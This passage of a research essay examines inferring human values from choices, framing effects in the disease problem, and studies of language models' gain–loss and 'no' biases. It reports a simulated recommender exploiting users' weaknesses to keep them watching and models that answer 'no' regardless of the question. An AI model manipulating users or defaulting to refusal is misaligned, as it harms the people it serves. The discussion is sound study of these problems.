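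Similarly, we can reverse every reward in a sensible explanation and add a step to the planner that reverses them back before it acts. The behaviour stays the same and the program is barely longer. Favouring simpler explanations therefore can't distinguish a minister who wants to save lives from one who wants people to die but consistently acts against that aim.

These results assume a "reasonable" programming language, in which short programs can carry out steps such as reversing a sign or finding the largest number. Someone could invent a language in which the right explanation is a single character and all the others are very long. Nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general, but designing a language to favour the right explanation requires already knowing it.

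Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the right explanation, meaning one that fits human judgments about what is rational, is more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to specify the exact strength of every bias, including why an arbitrary number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Even if they are wrong, choosing by simplicity would at best leave the right explanation nearly tied with its reversed version.

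### Three explanations of the same choices

Most explanations the theorem allows are absurd, but several for the disease problem are not. Suppose a person chooses the sure programme when the text describes lives saved (the gain frame) and the gamble when it describes deaths (the loss frame). Suppose we can also measure how strongly they favour each option, and find that they treat the sure programme as better by the equivalent of 10 lives in the gain frame and the gamble as better by 20 in the loss frame.

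This person could have a stable preference and a biased planner. They care only about outcomes, and think the gamble is better by 5 lives. But the wording biases their planner by 15 lives, towards the sure programme in the gain frame and towards the gamble in the loss frame. The sure programme therefore comes out ahead by 15 − 5 = 10 lives in the gain frame, and the gamble by 15 + 5 = 20 in the loss frame.

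Or the person could really care about the wording. They value the sure programme 10 lives more than the gamble when the text describes survivors, and 20 lives less when it describes deaths. Their planner always picks the programme they value more.

The person could instead care about who causes the deaths. Their planner reasons well, but it interprets "400 people will die" as meaning that the programme kills them. If H, the earlier penalty for killing anyone, is 90, and R, the bonus for rescuing anyone, is 15, then the sure programme scores 2R/3 = 10 higher in the gain frame, and the gamble scores H/3 − 2R/3 = 20 higher in the loss frame.

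| Explanation | What the person wants | How the person chooses | What a system should recommend if the disease causes every death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased planner | Good outcomes, with a slight preference for the gamble | The wording pushes them one way or the other | The gamble, under either wording |
| Reward for wording | Outcomes that match a preferred description | Without mistakes | The sure programme to an official who writes about lives saved, the gamble to one who writes about deaths |
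| Misread cause | To avoid killing, and to rescue somebody | They read "will die" as "the programme kills" | The sure programme, under either wording |

The three explanations fit the choices equally well, down to the strength of each preference, but lead to three different recommendations.

If people's choices still changed with the wording after they had read that the disease causes every death, the explanation that they misread the cause would be wrong as it stands. But someone could keep the same reward function and change the planner, by claiming that people read "die" as "kill" even when the text states the cause. Experiments can refute a particular combination of reward function and planner, but not a reward function on its own.

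No choice experiment can show whether wording biases a person's planner or matters to their reward function. We can take any effect a wording has on the planner and move it into the reward function as a preference for that wording, and every choice under every possible wording stays the same.

### Watching people and intervening

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) find the same difficulty in another setting, where a user repeatedly picks from several options and learns how often each one succeeds. Some users misperceive the results at a fixed rate. For example, if an option succeeds half the time and a user mistakes one in five of its failures for a success, the user sees it succeed 60% of the time. This user behaves exactly like an accurate user whose option really does succeed 60% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only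 the choices can do no better than guess which of the two users they are watching.

Intervening can help an observer detect confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes. In one model, the observer makes the user's favourite option fail many times in a row. An accurate user gives up on it, while a user with a strong enough belief and bias keeps choosing it. The same test can fail when the bias is a fixed misperception. A user who sometimes overlooks successes but always notices failures will react to the forced failures as an accurate user would.

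Changing the wording of the disease problem is also an intervention, and it shows that the wording affects people's choices. But in the model of Biechy and colleagues, whether something is a failure does not depend on what the user thinks, so the user can be wrong about it. A reader of the disease problem, however, may know exactly how many people live and die under each programme and still choose differently when the wording changes.

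*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still learning to act on their preferences. Knowing that they will eventually choose almost as well as possible is generally not enough to recover all their preferences, because it may reveal little about how they rank the options they reject. Stronger guarantees are possible if they follow Boltzmann rationality, the logistic rule that reward models usually assume. But that rule requires people to know the exact value of each option, which the paper describes as unrealistic.

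### Assumptions that could choose between the explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing ingredients normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, compare them to the labels on training data. A system can't learn values from unlabelled behaviour, but it might if people label some of that behaviour as mistaken or sincere. Gorman and Armstrong add that when programmers correct what they see as obvious errors, they may be supplying such labels without noticing.

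The debiasing method of Horter and colleagues depends on labels of this kind. Their training data pair an answer that counts as correct with one that counts as biased. They also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct their bias detector, which could otherwise get the direction of a bias backwards. A designer would have to decide which explanation was right before labelling answers to the disease problem.

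We could assume that people are right about their own regrets. *Normative assumptions*, an essay on how to tell rewards from planners, suggests that people see themselves as partly irrational when they regret the decision itself and not just its result. Under this assumption, someone who regretted changing their answer because the wording changed would have a biased planner. But in the reflective tests, some people disowned the change and others defended it, so the assumption would give different explanations for different people. It also relies on people's statements about themselves, which can be biased. Asking other people to label the unreliable statements doesn't solve this, because their judgments can be biased too.

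A designer could instead stipulate that some features don't matter. According to *Normative assumptions*, much of what we call rationality is logic plus a theory of which situations are the same for practical purposes. People can prefer cereal in the morning and curry at lunch without being irrational, because we think the time of day matters to what someone wants to eat. Stipulating that wording doesn't matter rules out a reward that depends on wording. Stipulating that it doesn't matter who causes a death, as a consequentialist would, rules out the misread cause as well. But the philosophers in this debate disagree about exactly these claims.

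Knowledge of psychology could also help distinguish bias from preference. Armstrong illustrates this by comparing tastes with anchoring, the tendency for an arbitrary number to influence people's estimates. Suppose someone watches a film scene in which a wheel stops at either £0.01 or £100, then says how much they would pay for a bar of chocolate. They offer £1 after the low number and £3 after the high one. In another scene, a character bites into the bar and shows whether it contains nuts. The viewer offers £1 if it has no nuts and £3 if it does. The offers follow the same pattern in both cases, but most of us would call the wheel's effect a bias and the nuts' effect a taste.

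The difference between bias and preference could lie in how a person thinks. Suppose one part of the mind lists the features that seem relevant and another part sets a price. If nuts are on the list but the wheel affects the price without being on it, we can call the wheel's influence a bias. This assumes that people care only about the features on their list. It also requires knowing how the mind works, because a person whose mind listed the wheel but not the nuts could give the same prices, and then the influence of the nuts would be the bias.

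The answer for the disease problem is mixed. The experiments with selective descriptions suggest that wording directs people's attention without their noticing, which would make it more like the wheel. But someone who reads both versions and still thinks the version about deaths deserves a different response considers the wording relevant.

*Normative assumptions* describes a harder case that is closer to the disease problem. A buyer offers more after the seller compliments them and less after an insult. The author considers this partly rational, and fully rational if the exchange is broadcast to the world. Unlike an arbitrary number, an insult involves something people care about, even if the product is the same. So does the word "die", even though it changes nobody's fate in the epidemic. People could therefore know exactly how the word affects readers and still disagree about whether to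 call the effect a bias.

### Learning preferences and biases together

Once researchers have made their assumptions, a computer can estimate a person's preferences and biases at the same time. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) did this for an imaginary person walking through a small grid of streets to find a place to eat. The paper modelled temptation with hyperbolic discounting, in which delay reduces a reward's value steeply at first and more slowly after that. Someone who discounts this way might take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

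In one example, a person ate at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. On the way to the café, they took a longer route that avoided a doughnut shop, as if they expected to be tempted. A standard model would infer that they prefer doughnuts. The model of Evans and colleagues used the routes as well as the destinations, and put the probability that they preferred the café at 59%.

Evans and colleagues then asked 50 people to judge the same three trips, and 54% thought the person preferred the café. The researchers treat this as support for the model because people have a lot of practice working out what others want. The support is weak because, with a margin of error of 7 points either way, the true figure could easily be half. In their other experiments, people did often explain the routes by temptation or false beliefs, which was similar to the model's results.

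The researchers could infer temptation with the model because they had built it into the model's assumptions. They assumed that the person might discount the future hyperbolically, might or might not foresee doing so, might have false beliefs, and would otherwise choose by the logistic rule. Most importantly, they treated the pull of a nearby doughnut as part of the planner. Someone who believes that people really want the doughnut when they stand outside the shop could put the same pull into the reward function instead. Evans and colleagues mention framing effects as another systematic departure from rational choice, but their model does not include them.

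To add framing effects, the designer would also have to decide how wording biases choices, or pick a normative frame as some welfare economists do, before the model could infer which programme people prefer. In the 1981 answers, the fitted score of the sure programme was 0.94 above the gamble's in the gain frame and 1.27 below it in the loss frame. If the model treats the wording as a bias in the planner and assumes that the two wordings push people equally hard in opposite directions, the underlying preference is halfway between these differences, at about −0.17, which slightly favours the gamble. If only the loss frame distorts choices, the preference is +0.94, which clearly favours the sure programme. If only the gain frame does, it is −1.27, which clearly favours the gamble.

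### A different reward for each state of mind

Evans and colleagues assume that a single set of preferences lies behind the biases. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) doubt that a system could ever find that set. They argue that current methods capture a person's cognitive state at the time, which includes beliefs, emotions and biases as well as preferences. A system using such a method might infer that people like the misleading headlines they click on, or that a poor chess player is trying to lose.

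On this view, a reward model trained on answers to the loss frame describes what people want just after reading about deaths, and one trained on the gain frame describes what they want just after reading about survivors. Neither model necessarily describes what those people want in general. To recover a single "true" reward function, designers would need either a perfect account of how every bias distorts people's answers or people who answer without bias. Carroll and colleagues consider both unrealistic and question whether such a reward function exists.

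Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no course of action is best under every reward function a person could come to have. The disease problem is ambiguous if its two wordings produce reward functions that favour different programmes. They point out that a designer who declares one state of mind to be the right one is making a moral choice.

They also propose a more cautious rule. A system may act only if every reward function ranks the result at least as high as doing nothing, and it must not choose an option if another is at least as good under all of them and better under at least one. This rule wouldn't settle the disease problem, because it allows either programme. Both are better than letting all 600 people die, and each is the best option under one of the two reward functions.

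A system that learns people's biases in order to correct for them can also exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a recommender that picks a video each day for each of 150 users. Both the users' preferences and their irrational weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers, affected whether they watched to the end. A recommender that knew both and tried only to keep people watching got them to finish the video about 77% of the time, but left them worse off than if they had done something else. One that chose the best video for each user got them to finish 46% of the time, but left them better off.

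Gorman and Armstrong chose how much each weakness mattered in the simulation, so it does not measure how harmful real recommenders are. But the risk applies to framing, because a system that knows officials gamble when outcomes are described as deaths can steer them towards either programme by choosing its words.

### How much other evidence helps

An obvious reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is that we don't have to consider every possible pair of reward and planner, because we know a great deal about people besides their choices, including what they say, how they react and how human minds generally work. This knowledge gives us good reason to reject, for example, the explanation that respondents to the disease problem wanted all 600 people to die but chose poorly for that goal.

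Armstrong and Mindermann largely accept this. They say their result is "no reason for despair", and hope a few modest assumptions will let a system learn the rest from data. People routinely judge what others want, and often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want his money and think her cards are better, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think his cards are better. We could probably find out which by watching what she does when she knows his cards. But they note that we already rely on many normative assumptions when we interpret another person's behaviour. Extra evidence about people helps because we share a way of interpreting it.

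That is enough to dismiss the absurd explanations and handle biases that almost everyone recognises. *Normative assumptions* notes that hardly anyone defends paying more for a product because of a random number. A designer can label such cases as biases with some confidence, and a model like that of Evans and colleagues can then estimate how strong the bias is.

The disease problem is harder because even people who understand it well disagree about it. Prospect theory fits either the biased planner or the reward for wording, and philosophers have defended a version of the misread cause. Armstrong and Mindermann cite similar disagreements in other cases. Slovic and Tversky's participants, for example, disagreed about which choices between lotteries were rational. Another study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. *Normative assumptions*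 also concedes that different people and cultures would resolve conflicts between their values very differently.

More evidence can settle the factual parts of the dispute. Researchers can find out whether readers think the programme kills people, which would support or undermine the explanation that they misread the description. They can also find out whether people notice that the wording influences them and whether they would reject that influence. But two people could agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether a preference that depends on wording should be followed.

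A designer who doesn't want to take sides could give each explanation a probability and let the system update it as data come in. This would work for the misread cause if the designer first specified how people read texts that state the cause of death. It would not distinguish the biased planner from the reward for wording. These two predict each choice equally well, so if they started with equal probabilities, they would still have equal probabilities after a million choices.

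## Reproducing frame-dependent judgments in an AI system

Choices alone can't show whether wording misleads people or matters to them, so a designer might leave that question open and build a system that reproduces people's frame-dependent judgments. Such a system answers each request the way people would answer it under the same wording.

An AI system could copy a divided group in two ways. It could match people's proportions, so that after learning from the 1981 answers it would recommend the gamble to 28% of the officials who ask about lives saved. Two officials who sent the same words could then get opposite advice by chance. Or it could always give the majority's answer, which is more predictable but widens the gap between the frames from 50 points to 100.

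### Why ordinary training tends to copy the pattern

An AI system can reproduce frame-dependent judgments without anyone intending it to. During pretraining, language models learn to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, most of it written by people. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that this text contains people's reasoning shortcuts as well as their language. A model may learn both. If writers who describe an epidemic in terms of deaths more often go on to favour a gamble, a model that predicts their words well will favour it too.

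Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further to behave as an assistant, often with human comparisons of its responses. The reward model's input includes the wording of the problem, so it fits people's conflicting answers best by scoring the sure programme highly when the outcomes are described as people "saved" and poorly when they are described as people who will "die".

The last step can exaggerate the pattern. Developers train the system to produce high-scoring responses, and in the gain frame the sure programme scores higher even though 28% of people rejected it. Unrestrained, this training would produce a system that always chooses the sure programme in the gain frame and always gambles in the other. Developers usually limit how far the training can move a model, which reduces the exaggeration but doesn't rule it out.

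### Gain and loss wording in six models

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) reports 11,519 choices from six models. Each of the four scenarios put 600 units at risk: people in an outbreak, thousands of dollars in a reserve fund, pieces of city equipment in a storm, or hectares of forest in a wildfire. The safe option always saved a third of the units, and the gamble saved either all of them or none. Each scenario had a gain version and a loss version.

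In some runs the models had only the scenario. In others they could first open up to two, three or four of seven information cards on topics such as cost, timing and the worst case. The table shows how often each model chose the safe option without cards, and how far that share fell when the wording changed from gains to losses.

| Model | Safe choices, gain wording, no cards | Safe choices, loss wording, no cards | Gap, no cards (points) | Gap, up to 2 cards | Gap, up to 4 cards |
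|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 36 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 17 | 7 |

Without cards, all six models showed the human pattern, and five of the six gaps were larger than the roughly 30 points found in large surveys of people. The comparison is rough because the surveys used only the disease problem, while three of these four scenarios don't involve lives.

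Every model showed a smaller gap when it read two cards, but this is weaker evidence for the value of information than it looks, because most of the cards count against the gamble. In the outbreak, for example, they add that the gamble takes two weeks to work and has unknown side effects, which gave the models a new reason to play safe under either wording. The runs with cards also used a different prompt format, and for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3 the gap grew again between two cards and four.

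The results for the outbreak, the only scenario about lives, are less encouraging than the totals. Across all runs with cards, GPT-4.1 chose the safe programme in 90 of 90 cases when the wording was about people saved, but in only 66 of 90 when the wording was that 400 people "will die for certain". In the other three scenarios, it chose the safe option at least 89 times out of 90 under either wording. With cards, the gap between the two wordings of the outbreak scenario ranged from about 16 percentage points for Qwen3 to 53 for GPT-4o-mini. Chandramouli and Gernand suggest that the models may recognise the famous disease problem from their training text, or may respond to the explicit mention of deaths, but they tested neither explanation.

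All six models date from 2024 or 2025 and answered without first writing out their reasoning. Chandramouli and Gernand report that Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik compared 20 models in 2026 and found that conversational models were sensitive to the frame in risky choices, while reasoning models largely were not. Large framing gaps are therefore well established for older models that answer directly, but may be much smaller in models that reason first.

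### Advice and probabilities

The advice newer models give still depends on wording. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (*Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, 2026) wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal rights, in which someone considers a step such as adopting a treatment. They worded each chance of success as a gain ("80% chance of success"), as an equivalent loss ("20% chance of not succeeding") and neutrally. Seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered yes, no or uncertain.

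Answers differed between the gain and loss versions in 32.4% of cases, but switched directly between yes and no in only 0.63%. Most changes were from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording, or from "yes" to "uncertain". In a smaller follow-up with three of the models, changing the frame produced much more disagreement than repeating the same question. Qwen3-VL-235B, which wrote out its reasoning, still changed its answer in 21.6% of cases, so reasoning does not prevent every kind of framing effect.

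These scenarios concern personal decisions, not how many people live or die. In the disease problem, describing outcomes as deaths makes people more willing to gamble, but loss wording made the models more reluctant to recommend a risky step. Similarly, people judge ground beef as fattier when told what percentage is fat than when told what percentage is lean, because a negative description makes something look worse. A system that copies human framing effects would have to copy several, which can shift judgments in opposite directions.

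*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) shows that testing only a model's choices can miss a framing effect. The study gave the original disease problem and an edited version to Jev, a model that, instead of writing text, returns decisions and probabilities for other software to use. In the original problem, Jev chose the sure programme in all 500 gain-frame responses and in 97% of the loss-frame responses, but the probability it assigned to the gamble was about 34 points higher in the loss frame.

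Jev's average confidence in its choice fell from about 90% in the gain frame to between 16% and 25% in the loss frame. The wording would hardly matter if a ministry's software used only Jev's choice, but it would matter a great deal if the software acted on the probabilities, for example by calling in a human whenever confidence was low.

The edited version produced the reverse. Jev always chose the certain option, and loss wording lowered the probability of the gamble by about 11 points. This makes it doubtful that Jev has learned a general human attitude to gains and losses. Its answers also depended on the version in another famous problem, which, like the Linda problem, asks whether two things together can be likelier than one of them. Jev answered the original correctly all 500 times and the adaptation incorrectly all 500 times. Good behaviour on the published disease problem is therefore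 poor evidence of how a model will handle a real outbreak.

### Wording effects that people do not share

Some models also respond to wording in ways that people don't. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. In the moral dilemmas, the models showed a stronger omission bias than people did, meaning they more often preferred doing nothing to acting. Most models also tended to answer "no", whatever "no" meant in the question.

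404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example in which you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. One version asks whether you leave the call to help, and the other asks whether you stay on the call instead of helping. A model biased toward "no" tends to give that answer to both questions, which is contradictory. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, human responses do not show this bias.

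This study tested inaction and yes–no wording, not gain and loss frames, and its four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5) are now old. But the "no" bias could cause harm if an official in an epidemic asked a model separately whether to adopt the sure programme and whether to adopt the gamble. The model might answer "no" to both, and adopting neither would leave all 600 people to die.

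A designer who doesn't intervene in training therefore shouldn't assume that the system will faithfully reproduce human judgment. *Human Realignment* (Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim, 2025) likewise reports a pronounced mismatch between GPT's decisions and people's in dilemmas such as the trolley problem, where saving several people means sacrificing one.

### Whether pretraining or fine-tuning is the source

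Someone who wants to control these effects needs to know which stage of training produces them, and the evidence is divided. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two pretrained models separately on each of two instruction datasets, then measured 32 biases, including framing effects. Models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same fine-tuning data. Fine-tuned versions of two other pretrained models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, gave the same result.

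The models grouped more neatly by pretraining than by fine-tuning data, but the difference was modest. On a measure of neatness that runs from −1 to 1, grouping by pretraining scored 0.104 and grouping by fine-tuning data scored 0.028. The models were also small and several years old.

Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without fine-tuning and concluded instead that the omission and "no" biases probably come from fine-tuning for chatbot use. PsyPost reports that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed both biases while the pretrained version did not. Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments, did not show them either.

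These findings conflict less than they first appear to. Itzhak and colleagues think that pretraining creates a hidden tendency and that fine-tuning affects how strongly it shows, so a pretrained model could look unbiased. People don't have the "no" bias, so human writing is an unlikely source of it and fine-tuning is a plausible one. But people do show the gain–loss effect, so a model could pick it up during pretraining or fine-tuning. Neither study isolates that effect for choices about lives in a recent model.

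### The case for leaving people's judgments alone

The main argument for reproducing these judgments is that a designer has no authority to overrule the people whose values the system is supposed to learn. In the disease problem, both programmes save the same number of people on average, so a designer who "corrects" half of the respondents is choosing for them between a guarantee of saving some people and a chance of saving everyone, not fixing their arithmetic.

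In *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) make a broader version of this argument. They doubt that removing biases from a model makes it neutral, because someone has to decide what the unbiased answer would be. They also think biases can be useful. For example, a doctor may describe a treatment positively because the alternatives are worse, so a patient who responds to the description is responding to real information.

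People's views of their own answers also give some support for reproduction. In the experiment by McKenzie and colleagues, people who had answered the disease problem differently under the two wordings rated the difference as fairly reasonable. If a minister considers their own differing answers reasonable after seeing both descriptions, a system that gives one answer regardless of wording imposes a standard the minister rejects.

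But leaving the pattern in place is also a choice. Dentella and colleagues themselves point out that a self-driving car that fails to swerve away from a group of pedestrians is not neutral. A designer who lets a country's choice of programme depend on whether the options are worded with "saved" or "die" is not neutral either. Dentella and colleagues also don't recommend keeping every bias. One of the two options they describe is to keep those that work well in practice, which requires someone to judge the results.

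It is also unclear whose judgment the system would be respecting. Each of Tversky and Kahneman's respondents read one wording and chose one programme, so none endorsed a policy of choosing the certain option when officials mention survivors and the gamble when they mention deaths. That policy appears only when a designer combines the two groups' answers. When Frisch showed students both versions, only about three of 31 thought people should treat them differently. The argument from respect is therefore good for individuals who have seen both wordings and stand by both answers, but much weaker for a system that copies the majority in each group.

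### How a faithful copy can give up twenty lives

Suppose a ministry already has a programme that will save 210 of 600 people for certain. A new report describes this programme and a proposed replacement, the usual gamble, in terms of deaths. The ministry's system copies human judgments as prospect theory describes them, using the value function from the 1992 article and the stated probabilities.

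Under the current programme, 390 people will die, which has a badness of 390^0.88, or about 191. The gamble's badness is about 186, as in the original problem, so the system recommends the gamble.

Before anyone knows how the gamble will turn out, a second report arrives with a possible replacement, a programme that saves 190 people for certain. The report describes both options in terms of lives saved. In this frame the gamble is worth about 93 and the new programme is worth 190^0.88, or about 101, so the system recommends the new programme.

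| Report | Sure programme | Gamble | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, about deaths | 390 die (badness 191) | 2/3 chance that 600 die (badness 186) | Give up the sure programme for the gamble |
| Second, about lives saved | 190 saved (value 101) | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved (value 93) | Give up the gamble for the sure programme |

The ministry began with 210 certain survivors and now has 190, so twenty more people will die with no benefit to anyone. Neither report contained a false statement, and each recommendation matches what the value function predicts people would choose.

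The loss can exceed 20 lives. In the loss frame, this system would give up any sure programme that saves 221 people or fewer for the gamble. In the gain frame, it would swap the gamble for any sure programme that saves at least 173. Two reports could therefore reduce the number saved from 221 to 173, a loss of 48 lives. Another pair could reduce it from 173 to 130, using a gamble with a 26% chance of saving everyone. With the 1992 decision weights, the system still makes both of the original trades, but it favours the first much more strongly and the second very slightly less.

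The same habits could also save more lives. If the ministry started with a programme that saved 190 people, a report about deaths could move it to the gamble, and a report about lives saved could then move it to a programme that saved 210. The system therefore does not always lose lives, but nothing in it prevents such losses, because the outcome depends on which offers arrive and how they are worded.

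Because the formula comes from choices about money, these numbers do not predict how many lives a real system would give up. The experiments above also do not show how often real models would make both trades. Chandramouli and Gernand asked a model each question in a new conversation, as did Zhang and colleagues.

### Refusing the second trade

A defender of reproducing these judgments can reply that the system only needs to remember which options it has given up and refuse any option that is certainly worse than one of them. After giving up 210 certain survivors, it would refuse 190 and keep the gamble. This rule blocks the sequence, and people with incomplete preferences could follow it without ranking the gamble against either sure programme.

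However, under this rule the system refuses the sure 190 when the second report arrives, although most people who read that report would take it. The system therefore stops reproducing their judgment where the frames conflict. It could instead anticipate the second report and keep the original 210, but then it would depart from the answer people give to the first report. Either way, it has to choose which frame's answer to abandon, and reproducing people's judgments was meant to avoid that choice.

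The system's advice would also depend on history. Suppose a second ministry started with the gamble and never had the programme for 210 people. Both ministries now face the same options, described in the same words, with the same number of people at risk. The system would recommend that the first keep the gamble and the second take the sure 190, even though they differ only in that the first once had a programme that is no longer available.

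The memory would have to extend beyond one conversation, because different officials may ask the two questions in separate sessions or ask two copies of the system. A system that remembered everything about a single outbreak would still miss the loss in the earlier example of two outbreaks, where playing safe in one and gambling in the other saves ten fewer people at the same odds. Neither choice is worse than any option the ministry rejected in the same outbreak, so the system would have to add the two choices together to detect the loss.

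### Control by whoever words the question

Even if no sequence of trades ever occurred, the person who writes the request could control the choices of a system that reproduces framing effects. An adviser who wants the gamble can describe deaths, and one who wants the sure programme can describe survivors. Without cards, changing the wording from survivors to deaths reduced Llama 4 Maverick's safe choices from 84% to 5%, so an adviser could come close to determining its choice.

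Changing "saved" to "die" is only one way to reframe a decision. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, rewrote moral dilemmas, medical triage decisions, court cases and conflicts between personal obligations without changing the facts. Some versions stressed a particular value, for instance, while others described one option's consequences as immediate and the other's as distant. The researchers worded each version to favour the option the model had first rejected, and on average 28.6% of decisions flipped.

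Part of that figure comes from instability rather than framing. In the triage cases, where the model decides which patients to treat first, changing the time horizon flipped 78.8% of Llama 3.1 8B's decisions, but a paraphrase not meant to favour either option also flipped 42.2%. The main tests used three small models, so larger ones may be steadier. To an adviser, though, the source of a flip makes no difference, because the answer changes in both cases.

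Framing can sway people in the same way, and advisers have always chosen their words with care. But an adviser usually gets one chance to present a choice to a minister, who may remember an earlier version or ask a colleague. With an AI system, the adviser can privately try a dozen wordings, keep the one that produces the desired answer and tell the minister only that the system recommended it, so that it looks like an independent opinion.

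The person who words the question may also have no aim in choosing the words. A form might ask for "expected deaths" because someone designed it that way years ago, and a translator or a junior official might pick the other word. Following the wording would make sense if the minister had chosen it to express a considered priority, but a system that sees only the text can't tell whether that happened.

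### Whether people want machines to judge as they do

If designers should respect people's judgments, they should presumably also respect people's judgments about machines. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) distinguishes three standards a designer might follow: how a human should act in a situation, how an AI system should act in it, and how a designer should program the system to act. A designer who reproduces people's frame-dependent judgments in an AI system assumes that the first standard is the right one for a machine.

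In one study, 1,002 American adults considered a runaway mine train with four miners on board. If nobody diverts the train, all four will die, but diverting it will kill one miner on a side track. Each participant judged one of four agents and said whether diverting the train (or programming the robot to divert it) was permissible and whether the agent should do it.

| Agent | Permissible | Should do it |
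|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A repair robot that engineers programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Participants gave similar answers for the repairman and the plain robot, which gives some support to using human standards for machines. But the share who thought the engineers should program the robot to divert the train was 13.4 points lower than the share who thought the plain robot should divert it (p = 0.001). The gap between the engineers and the repairman was 7.8 points, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.058). These results are good evidence that people judge designers differently from machines, but only suggestive evidence that they judge designers differently from other humans. In every case, most participants favoured saving the four.

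Chen and Xie offer two possible explanations. Participants may object to turning a tragic exception into a standing rule, or to giving such decisions to a machine at all. The first explanation is directly relevant to reproducing frame-dependent judgments, because a person who answers the disease problem makes one choice, while a designer who copies that answer into an AI system makes a rule for every future outbreak. People might accept inconsistency in their own choices but not in a rule. The study can't confirm this because it neither varied gain and loss wording nor asked whether a machine should give the same answer to both.

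Its results also show something close to a framing effect. The share of participants who thought the robot should divert the train fell by 10.4 percentage points (p = 0.008) when the survey mentioned the robot's programmers, even though every repair robot has programmers and mentioning them changes nothing about the accident. Some participants may have inferred that the engineers had planned for this exact case, which would be new information. If they did not, people's views about how a machine should judge depend on how the survey describes the machine, and designers who consult the public would need to test several descriptions before relying on the answers.

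## Averaging judgments across frames

If a system copies people's frame-dependent judgments, whoever words the request can steer its answer. Averaging across wordings removes that influence, because the system forms a single view of the two programmes and gives it to every official. Designers can pool the choices people make under both wordings, or they can estimate how much each programme is worth under each wording and average those values. The two methods can recommend different programmes even when both treat the wordings equally.

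### Pooling choices

To pool choices, a designer strips the wording from the training examples and keeps only the outcomes and probabilities. "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" both become "200 of 600 people live for certain", and the reward model must give each programme one score. If a fraction g of the examples came from the gain frame, the share of the 1981 choices that favour the sure programme is

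p = 0.72g + 0.22(1 − g),

and the logistic rule sets β times the sure programme's score advantage at ln(p / (1 − p)).

| Gain-frame share of the data | Choices for the sure programme | Fitted advantage of the sure programme (with β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22% | −1.27 |
| 20% | 32% | −0.75 |
| 50% | 47% | −0.12 |
| 80% | 62% | +0.49 |
| 100% | 72% | +0.94 |

The same people, with the same values, could have produced every row. But the model learns to gamble with lives when 20% of the examples mention survivors and to choose the safe option when 80% do, with the switch at 56%.

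Designers may not choose this mix of frames deliberately. If most of the examples come from medical reports that give survival rates, the model will learn a preference for certainty that partly reflects how doctors write, and will apply it to outbreaks, floods and anything else that puts lives at risk. Once the wording is removed, nobody inspecting the data can tell which examples mentioned deaths. A designer who wants to pool choices should therefore record the frame of each example and set the mix before deleting the wording.

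An even mix of the frames is the obvious choice, but its result depends on the sample. It slightly favours the gamble in the 1981 answers. It gives the sure programme 51% and an advantage of +0.05 in the 42-country survey from the COVID-19 outbreak, and 57% and +0.30 among the Mechanical Turk workers.

A fitted advantage close to zero is also misleading, because under the logistic rule it means that people barely care which programme the ministry adopts. In 1981, each wording produced a majority of more than 70%, but the two majorities favoured opposite programmes, and pooling them made people look indifferent. A system trained this way could let a small difference in cost decide which programme to choose.

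### Counting the people whom the wording does not move

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, describe a related problem with referendums. Suppose the wording of the question changes some people's votes, and officials print each of two wordings on half the ballots. Voters swayed by the wording will split evenly and pull the total towards 50%, which could defeat a proposal that needs a supermajority. Goldin and Reck suggest it may be better to count only the people who would vote the same way under either wording.

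Finding these people seems impossible when each person sees only one version. Goldin and Reck show that group percentages are enough under four assumptions:

1. The wording does not change which option a person prefers.
2. The people who see one wording are similar to those who see the other, as they would be if chance decided.
3. Anyone who would make the same choice under both wordings prefers what they choose.
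4. The wording pushes everyone it affects in the same direction.

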